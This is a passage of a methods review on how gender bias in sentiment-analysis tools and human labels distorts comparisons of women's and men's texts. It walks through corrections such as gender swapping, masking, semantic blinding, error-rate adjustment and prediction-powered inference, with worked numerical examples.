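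The choice of words matters more. VADER scored short lists of words, not the descriptions, so a common word such as "happy" counted no more than the twentieth word on the list. The negative topic for female faces also included "hair" and "brown", which are neutral. A word with a lexicon score of −1.5 has a compound score of −0.36, so replacing it with a neutral word raises the average of 20 words by 0.018. Three such replacements would add 0.054, about a third of the reported gap.

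The average fell from the positive to the negative topic by 0.38 for female faces and by 0.41 for male faces. The difference between these falls is −0.03, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.20. Twenty words per topic are too few for a precise estimate, so the true difference could be more than half as large as the fall itself, in either direction.

Shi and Morstatter (2026), in *Gender Attribution in Causal Beliefs*, also used VADER but found more negative scores for women. They selected tweets that present a woman or a man as the cause of something, such as one blaming the writer's mother for trust issues. The tweets about female causes were more often negative on each of the three days they examined. A constant offset in VADER could not produce both this result and the one for faces.

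How the researchers selected the tweets could still contribute to the gap. An insult such as "bitch" can both mark the cause as female and lower the VADER score, even in a joke between friends. Shi and Morstatter checked that a language model had identified the gender correctly, but they report no check of VADER's scores for gender bias. They also show the gap only in a chart, so its size is hard to compare with a known offset.

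### Steeper declines and shrinking gaps

In the children's poems, average valence fell by about 0.04 between first and twelfth grade, and it fell more steeply for girls than for boys. Unequal scale factors could explain the steeper decline for girls, though a constant offset could not. If 0.5 is neutral, girls' poems averaged 0.136 above neutral and boys' poems 0.113. A scale factor 20% larger for girls (0.136 / 0.113 = 1.20) would produce both the higher average and a 20% steeper decline, even if girls and boys felt the same.

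Hipson and Mohammad similarly suggest that girls may have a richer emotional vocabulary and so use more positive words at an early age, which leaves more room for a decline later. Earlier studies that asked children about their moods found a steeper decline among boys, which is another reason for doubt. The poems in each grade also came from different children, with only 667 from eleventh grade and 11,479 from fifth. The steeper decline in girls' poems is therefore weaker evidence about their feelings than it first appears, even though it is a comparison of changes.

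*How Male and Female Literary Authors Write About Affect Across Cultures* (Lettieri, Handjaras and colleagues, 2023) used the Warriner ratings to score 2,281 novels and other narratives from three centuries. Women's books scored as more positive for most of the period, but the gap had almost disappeared in the last two decades. The narrowing of the gap is more reliable than its size at the end of the period.

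The researchers scored men's books with men's ratings of words and women's books with women's ratings. Men's ratings are slightly higher on average, so the same book would score roughly 0.13 points higher if written by a man than by a woman. That offset is the same in every period, provided the mix of words stays similar, so it doesn't explain why the gap shrank. But it does affect the conclusion that women and men now write equally positive books, because if their measured averages are equal, women's books may still be about 0.13 points more positive when both are scored with the same ratings.

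The evidence for a gap over the whole period is stronger. Lettieri and colleagues also used LIWC, which applies one word list to everyone, and found that positive words made up 2.13% of women's books and 2.02% of men's. Among the 339 words that one sex used significantly more often than the other, those typical of women had valence ratings 1.22 points higher than those typical of men. This difference is about nine times the offset from the raters and in the opposite direction. It covers only words that women and men used differently, so the gap between whole books is much smaller.

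Andrich's study also tracks tone over time. In most election years of the 2010s, women in both parties received slightly more positive coverage than men. A constant offset in the tool's scores would produce the same pattern, so the repetition adds little evidence that the advantage is real. Years when the gap widened or reversed are more informative, unless the subjects of the articles changed at the same time.

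### Checking one result with different tools

*Sentiment on the Campaign Trail*, by Barnes, Crabtree and colleagues, checked its measurements more thoroughly than the other studies. It analyzed 164,496 tweets by 2,662 candidates in the British general elections of 2017 and 2019. Its main tool was the Harvard-IV dictionary, which lists 2,005 positive and 1,637 negative words. A tweet's positive score is the share of its words on the positive list, and its negative score is the share on the negative list.

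After adjusting for governing party, incumbency, region and year, women's positive scores were 0.016 higher than men's (about 0.11 standard deviations) and their negative scores were 0.007 lower (about 0.07 standard deviations). A tweet contained about 12 scored words, so women used roughly one extra positive word in every five tweets. This comparison concerns score levels. Because the scores are shares of words, offsets from gender-swap tests of valence scores can't be converted to the same scale.

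The dictionary makes errors. For example, it gave a positive score of 0.333 and a negative score of 0 to a Conservative candidate's tweet that offered sympathy after a terrorist attack and declared that the terrorists would not win. If women tweeted more about care and support for vulnerable people, they could use more positive words without being more cheerful.

Barnes and colleagues therefore had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, label the tweets as well. Women's tweets were 10 percentage points more likely to be positive and 8 points less likely to be negative. The researchers also had two people code 200 tweets:

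| Correlation with the two human coders | Positive sentiment | Negative sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard-IV dictionary | 0.45 and 0.42 | 0.38 and 0.32 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.63 and 0.59 | 0.70 and 0.74 |

The language model agreed with the coders about as well as they agreed with each other (correlations of 0.66 for positive and 0.70 for negative sentiment). Its instructions closely resembled theirs, which may have helped. One coder was an author of the study. The researchers did not report the correlations separately for women's and men's tweets, so this check supports the tools' general accuracy but can't reveal bias related to the tweet author's gender.

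The direction of the gaps is better evidence against such a bias. On TalkLife, tools missed more of men's emotions, both positive and negative. That alone would make women appear to express positive moods about 14% more often than men. GPT-4.1-mini rated roughly half of the candidates' tweets positive, so an error of that size could create about 6 of the 10 percentage points in the positive gap. But the same bias would also make women's tweets look more negative than men's, and they looked less negative. If the tools did miss more of men's negativity, the real gap in negative tweets is larger than the reported one.

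The finding that women's campaign tweets are less negative than men's is therefore one of the more convincing results of this kind. The difference could still arise because women and men tweet about different subjects. Adding the candidates' parties to the dictionary model also reduced the gap in negativity among challengers from 0.005 to 0.003.

The finer comparisons, where differences are usually small, held up less well when the tool changed. With the dictionary, the gaps between women and men were larger among incumbents and members of the governing party than among challengers and the opposition. With GPT-4.1-mini, these differences were no longer statistically significant.

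Barnes and colleagues also examined more than a million replies to find out whether voters punish women for being negative. The dictionary found slightly more negative words in replies to women than in replies to men, while GPT-4.1-mini labelled fewer of the replies to women as negative. Both tools agreed on one point: a candidate's negativity made more difference to the replies if the candidate was a woman. In the language model's results, the gap between women and men in the probability of a negative reply was

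when the candidate's tweet was not negative: −3.1 points

when the candidate's tweet was negative: −3.1 + 3.4 = +0.3 points

Women who went negative received about as many negative replies as men who did, but among everyone else, women received fewer than men. Women who go negative seem to lose an advantage rather than suffer a special penalty. A constant offset in the language model could change this interpretation, because it would shift the gender gap by the same amount in both groups.

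A negative reply may also agree with the candidate's criticism, so Barnes and colleagues looked at likes, which can be counted without a sentiment tool. For very negative tweets, their model predicts 13.3 likes for men and 4.9 for women, and the gap in the number of likes grows as tweets become more negative. They interpret this as further evidence of a backlash against women. But the same model implies a larger percentage increase for women, with very negative tweets getting about 97% more likes than tweets with no negative words, compared with 84% more for men.

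## Checking for gender bias and correcting the estimates

Most of the studies in the previous section report no test for gender bias on the texts they analyzed. Testing for bias related to the gender of the people mentioned takes little work, because a program can change their gender in the texts and score them again. Testing for bias related to the author's gender takes more work, because researchers need independent labels for a sample of texts by women and men.

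### Swapping gender in a study's own texts

Gender gaps vary so much between tools and kinds of text that results from template sentences are a poor guide to any particular forum. Analysts can instead run a gender-swap test on their own texts and recalculate the gap between the groups from the swapped versions.

In the earlier example, a tool adds 0.05 to any post about a woman. Suppose 60% of women's posts and 30% of men's are about women, all the others are about men, and both groups are equally cheerful. Women's original posts then score 0.015 higher than men's on average. After the swap, 40% of women's posts and 70% of men's are about women, so women's posts score 0.015 lower. The two gaps average to zero, the correct result. Half the difference between them, 0.015, is the amount that bias by person mentioned added to the original gap.

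Averaging each text's original and swapped scores therefore corrects the comparison, but only partly if many posts mention nobody. Suppose the remaining posts in the example are about the weather, and the tool treats words for men as neutral. After averaging, each post about a woman keeps half of its offset, and women still lead by 0.0075.

Swapping gendered words is also harder in real texts than in templates, which is why Kiritchenko and Mohammad avoided real texts. A program has to change "her" to "his" in one sentence and to "him" in another, and a swapped sentence like "He is pregnant" may get an odd score for reasons unrelated to bias. Someone should read a few dozen swapped texts before trusting the result.

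### Five tools and an earthquake

Yeganegi, Hassani and Komendantova (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Bias in Social Media Sentiment Analysis*, added a third version of each text, with neutral words such as "spouse" for "wife". Their corrected score is a weighted average of the three versions, with equal weights unless the analyst has a reason to trust one version more:

corrected score = (original + swapped + neutral) / 3

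They also defined a bias index:

index = |original − neutral| + |swapped − neutral|

For tools that output probabilities for negative, neutral and positive sentiment, the method adds up this index over the three classes. It needs no retraining, so it also works with commercial services.

They applied it to 10,053 posts on X (formerly Twitter) about the September 2023 earthquake in Morocco, all published the morning after it struck. Only 137 of the posts contained gendered words. GPT-3.5-turbo found these words and suggested the replacements. The last column below follows from the index, because swapping gender can change a score by no more than the index and the probability of any one class by no more than half the index.

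| Tool | Output | Average index | Largest possible average change from a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentimentR | score | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| TextBlob | score | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Microsoft Azure | probabilities | 0.184 | 0.092 |
| RoBERTa | probabilities | 0.072 | 0.036 |
| VADER | probabilities | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

Yeganegi and colleagues conclude that none of the tools had a drastically large gender bias, though none was completely free of it. The effect on the average over all the posts is even smaller than this suggests. Even if Azure's probabilities had shifted by 0.092 in the same direction in all 137 posts, the overall average would have moved by only 0.001. The shift would be larger for a forum about family life, where most posts mention a wife, a son or a mother.

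VADER labelled every post neutral, so its low index is not a reason to choose it. This probably happened because the researchers used the largest of its negative, neutral and positive shares instead of the compound score.

The index can also be high when there is no gender gap. SentimentR scored both "My wife is in an earthquake" and "My husband is in an earthquake" at −0.20, but scored the version with "spouse" at 0.04. The index for this set is 0.49, among the highest for SentimentR, and the correction raises the scores of both gendered sentences to −0.12. The difference evidently comes from the word "spouse", not from gender. Neutral words can be rare or odd ("pibling" for an aunt or uncle), so averaging only the original and gender-swapped versions is usually safer.

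The index also does not show which gender benefits. SentimentR scored "daughter" 0.24 above "son" but "sister" 0.16 below "brother". Across the nine pairs of relatives in these sentences, the women's versions averaged only 0.004 higher. Anyone comparing group averages should therefore report the sign of the average difference as well as its size.

### Masking gendered words

A simpler remedy is to delete gendered words and names or replace them with a placeholder, as Marjanovic and colleagues did with references to politicians. "She missed the train" and "He missed the train" both become "[person] missed the train", so a tool has to give them the same score. Because masked texts pass any gender-swap test automatically, passing is no longer evidence that a comparison is unbiased.

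Masking leaves the rest of the vocabulary in place, so "[Person] cried when the bridesmaids came in" is still recognizably more likely to be about a woman than "[Person] cried when the final whistle blew". Words with feminine associations tended to be more positive in the Glasgow ratings, but most of them do not refer to a person, so a masking program would leave them in. Deleting them too would remove much of what the texts are about.

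Masking can also remove information that a tool needs, such as whether a husband or a wife terrified the writer. Lists of masked words are never complete. For example, Ungless and colleagues found commercial tools that seemed to ignore "gay" but not rarer terms. With a lexicon, analysts can be more precise by looking up the gendered words that occur in their texts and giving both members of each pair the same score.

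### Semantic blinding

A developer can hide every word from the network that scores the text, instead of removing only selected words. *Eradicating Social Biases in Sentiment Analysis using Semantic Blinding* (Plisiecki, 2024) describes a model that does this in three steps. First, a separate model estimates the emotional value of each word. Next, a grammar program works out how the words in each sentence depend on one another. Finally, a neural network combines the emotional values along these grammatical links into a score for the whole text. For the phrase "not happy", the network might receive a positive adjective with a negation attached, but not the word "happy" itself. Even if annotators gave low scores to texts about a certain politician, the network can't learn to associate that politician's name with negativity.

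This reduces accuracy somewhat. On Polish political posts, the correlation with human valence ratings was 0.72, compared with 0.88 for an ordinary transformer (a neural network of the same family as BERT) and 0.57 for a lexicon average. On English sentences it was 0.62, compared with 0.75 for a transformer and 0.46 for VADER. The extra random error matters little in an average over thousands of texts, but less accurate models often give scores closer to the middle of the scale, which shrinks real differences between groups too.

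Plisiecki tested for bias by having the Polish models score the names of well-known politicians, alone and in sentences, and checking how much party and gender explained the scores. The scale apparently runs from 0 to 100.

| Text | Variation explained by party and gender: transformer | Blinded model | Higher score for women: transformer | Blinded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names alone | 67% | 8% | 9.8 | 8.1 |
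| Neutral sentences | 52% | 14% | 10.1 | 3.2 |
| Political sentences | 66% | 10% | 1.9 | 2.1 |

With 22 politicians and five explanatory variables, chance alone would explain about 24% of the variation (5/21), so the blinded model shows no sign of a systematic pattern. In a further test that combined party and gender, the transformer's bias fell by about 78%.

The evidence is much weaker for gender alone. The advantage for women's names fell only from 9.8 to 8.1 points, and in political sentences it did not fall at all. None of the blinded model's gender differences is statistically significant, but the 8.1-point difference has a standard error of 9.7, so the true difference could be zero or more than 20 points. A name can still affect the blinded network through the emotional value from the first step. Blinding protects against bias in the labels for whole texts, but if "mother" has a higher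 word score than "father", that difference directly affects the result.

### Correcting shares with error rates

None of these methods addresses bias related to the author's gender. Yeganegi and colleagues point out that their index can't measure the effect of women and men choosing different words. Changing the classifier helps only a little, since the loss of training data outweighs the benefit of training on one gender's texts. Thelwall considers it more promising to drop words whose polarity differs between women and men, as Volkova and colleagues did. With any tool, analysts can measure its error rate for each gender and correct the totals.

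Suppose a tool labels posts as sad or not sad. An analyst draws a random sample of women's posts and one of men's, obtains reliable labels for both, and calculates the tool's detection rate and false-positive rate separately for each gender. Solving the earlier formula for the measured share then gives

true share = (measured share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and use it to estimate how many people have a disease from the results of an imperfect test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the same formula for language models that grade other models' answers.

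In the earlier example where a tool reported 44% of women's posts and 34% of men's as sad, the correction recovers the true share for both:

women: (0.44 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 40%

men: (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10) = 40%

Thelwall suggested a simpler correction, multiplying men's results by a factor that makes up for the feelings a tool misses. This matches the formula when the false-positive rate is zero. The formula then becomes measured share / detection rate, so the factor that makes men's results comparable with women's is the ratio of the detection rates, here 0.80 / 0.70 = 1.14. In the example, which does have false positives, this factor raises men's share from 34% to 39% and leaves a false gap of 5 points.

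Using the same error rates for both genders can be worse than no correction at all. With the average detection rate of 75% and the average false-positive rate of 15%, the example gives

women: (0.44 − 0.15) / (0.75 − 0.15) = 48%

men: (0.34 − 0.15) / (0.75 − 0.15) = 32%

Subtracting the same number from both shares leaves the false gap unchanged, but dividing by 0.60 widens it from 10 points to almost 17. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in comparisons of two AI models. On a set of biology questions, the grading model separated right from wrong answers much better for one AI model than for the other. Correcting both models' scores with shared rates produced a confident result in the wrong direction.

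The formula also fails when the measured share is close to the false-positive rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a classifier with a false-positive rate of 3.2%, set the corrected share to zero whenever the measured share was below that rate. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automated check reported no defects in a batch where human reviewers had confirmed 23, and no formula can recover the true count from a measured count of zero. The same paper warns against mixing units. For example, a detection rate for people who were sad at some point in a month can't be used to correct a share of posts.

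### Combining a few human labels with many machine labels

The correction by error rates works only for labels such as "sad", not for valence scores. Prediction-powered inference handles both. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate a group's average as

corrected average = tool's average over the unlabelled texts − average of (tool's score − human score) in the labelled sample

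Suppose a tool gives women's posts an average valence of 0.25 and men's 0.20. People then score 300 random posts from each group. If the tool's scores average 0.03 too high for the women's posts and are correct on average for the men's, the corrected averages are 0.22 and 0.20, and the gap shrinks from 0.05 to 0.02. Whatever the cause of the tool's errors, this method requires only that the posts people score are a random sample of the posts under study.

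The 95% margin of error for one group is

1.96 × √(variance of the tool's errors / labelled texts + variance of the tool's scores / unlabelled texts)

With many thousands of unlabelled posts, the second term hardly matters. If the tool's errors have a standard deviation of 0.30, the margin is 0.034 for each group and 0.048 for the gap. The corrected gap of 0.02 is smaller than its margin, so the true gap could easily be zero. Reducing the gap's margin to 0.01 would take about 6,900 labelled posts per group. Many published gaps are so small that their direction would remain uncertain after a correction based on few labelled posts.

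*PPI++* (2023) adds a weight to the method that controls how much the estimate relies on the tool. A weight of zero uses only the human labels, and a weight of one gives the original method. The best weight depends on the tool's accuracy, so a poor tool has little influence on the estimate.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the random error of each approach. With their formulas, one can calculate the margin of error for the gap in the example with sad posts, assuming 200 labelled posts per gender and a very large number of unlabelled ones:

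| Method | 95% margin of error for the gap |
|---|---|
| Correction by error rates | ±12.6 points |
| Human labels alone | ±9.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±8.5 points |
| PPI++ with the best weights | ±7.6 points |

In this case, correcting by error rates is less precise than using the 400 human labels alone. The correction makes sense mainly when the labelled texts aren't a random sample of the texts under study, for instance when an analyst has labelled posts from one year and wants to correct the estimates for several others. Even then, the error rates have to be the same in the labelled texts and the texts under study, and a new topic can change them.

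Design-based supervised learning goes a step further. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed it for social scientists who want to relate labels to characteristics such as an author's gender. The researcher chooses texts for human labelling at random, with a known probability for each text. A statistical model then learns to predict the human label from the tool's label and other information. To keep it from predicting labels it has already seen, the researcher splits the texts into several parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the others. Every text then gets a corrected label:

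if people labelled the text: prediction + (human label − prediction) / probability of selection

if they did not: prediction

A group's estimated mean is the average of these corrected labels over all its texts.

The corrected labels look strange one by one. Suppose people label 1% of the posts, and the model predicts a 60% chance of sadness for a kind of post that is really sad only 50% of the time. An unlabelled post counts as 0.6, a labelled sad one as 0.6 + 0.4 / 0.01 = 40.6, and a labelled post that isn't sad as 0.6 − 0.6 / 0.01 = −59.4. The labelled posts average −9.4, and the overall average is

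0.99 × 0.6 + 0.01 × (−9.4) = 0.50

which is the true share, although the model's prediction was wrong. If every text has the same chance of selection and the prediction is simply the tool's label, the method is almost identical to prediction-powered inference. Its advantage is that the chances can differ. A researcher can label 2% of men's posts and 1% of women's, or check more of the posts that the tool called neutral.

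Egami and colleagues tested the method with 100 human labels per dataset. On one dataset with six emotions, a language model labeled 70% of the texts correctly. Estimates of each emotion's share from its uncorrected labels had an average systematic error of 2.0 percentage points, and their 95% confidence intervals contained the true share only 67% of the time. The correction reduced the systematic error to 0.1 points and raised the intervals' coverage to 94%. But the typical total error, which includes random error, rose slightly from 2.9 to 3.2 points. A correction is justified despite the extra random error when the tool's error differs between women and men, because more data does not remove that difference.

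*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on four datasets, including product reviews labelled for sentiment. Design-based supervised learning was usually more accurate than prediction-powered inference but less reliable. On a dataset about misinformation, it did worse than the human labels alone. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 human labels. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), which covers 37 annotation tasks, found that such corrections reduce false findings but make researchers miss more real effects.

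### Whose labels count as correct

All of these corrections assume that the human labels are correct, so any gender bias in the labels will carry over to the corrected estimates. Suppose 40% of posts by each gender are sad, and annotators recognize 80% of the sad posts by women but only 70% of those by men, and never mislabel other posts as sad. They will label 32% of women's posts and 28% of men's as sad. Prediction-powered inference will converge on those figures even with a perfect tool, because it will treat the tool's correct answers as errors where they differ from the labels. Such bias is realistic, since annotators made more errors on men's descriptions of emotional events than on women's.

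The person mentioned in a text can also bias its labels. The Polish transformer in Plisiecki's test was trained on 10,000 posts labelled by annotators with training in psychology, yet its scores still depended heavily on the politician's party and gender. Plisiecki (2025), in *Words, Vectors, and Feelings*, attributes this to the annotators' personal biases. The original study, *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models* (2024), found some evidence that the annotators' political views matched the model's bias, but notes that associations from pretraining may also have contributed. Researchers can check their own annotators for gender bias by randomly showing each one either the original or a gender-swapped version of a text.

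Labels that writers give their own texts, such as Thelwall's star ratings and TalkLife's mood tags, are the right standard for a claim about how women and men felt, because they avoid annotators' misreadings. Annotators' labels are more suitable for a claim about what the texts express, because a writer's label may reflect a mood that the text doesn't express. The annotators shouldn't see the writer's name or photo, although they may still guess the writer's gender from the text.

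Most collections of text have no author labels, so researchers would have to contact the writers to get them. Many won't reply, and those who do may be unusually open about their feelings. The labelled posts are then no longer a random sample with known selection probabilities, so the guarantees of both correction methods no longer hold.

### A procedure for comparing two groups

1. Decide whether the claim is about feelings or about what the texts express, and whether it concerns a level or a change. Choose author labels or annotator labels accordingly.
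2. Choose the tool and its settings before looking at the gap between the groups. With a lexicon, check the scores of common gendered words.
3. Swap the gendered words in the study's own texts and calculate the gap again. If it moves noticeably, average the original and swapped scores, and use these averages in the remaining steps.
4. Draw a random sample from each group and have at least 200 texts per group labelled. If the claim is about a change, do this for both dates. To estimate a gap in valence to within a margin m, each group needs about 2 × (1.96 × standard deviation of the tool's errors / m)² labelled texts.
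5. Correct each group's average separately with prediction-powered inference, or with design-based supervised learning if some texts had a higher chance of selection. To get the margin of error, repeat the calculation on many random resamples of authors, not of posts, because one person's posts tend to resemble each other.
6. Publish the gap before and after correction, along with the tool's average error for each group. If the corrected interval includes zero, report that the direction of the gap is unknown.
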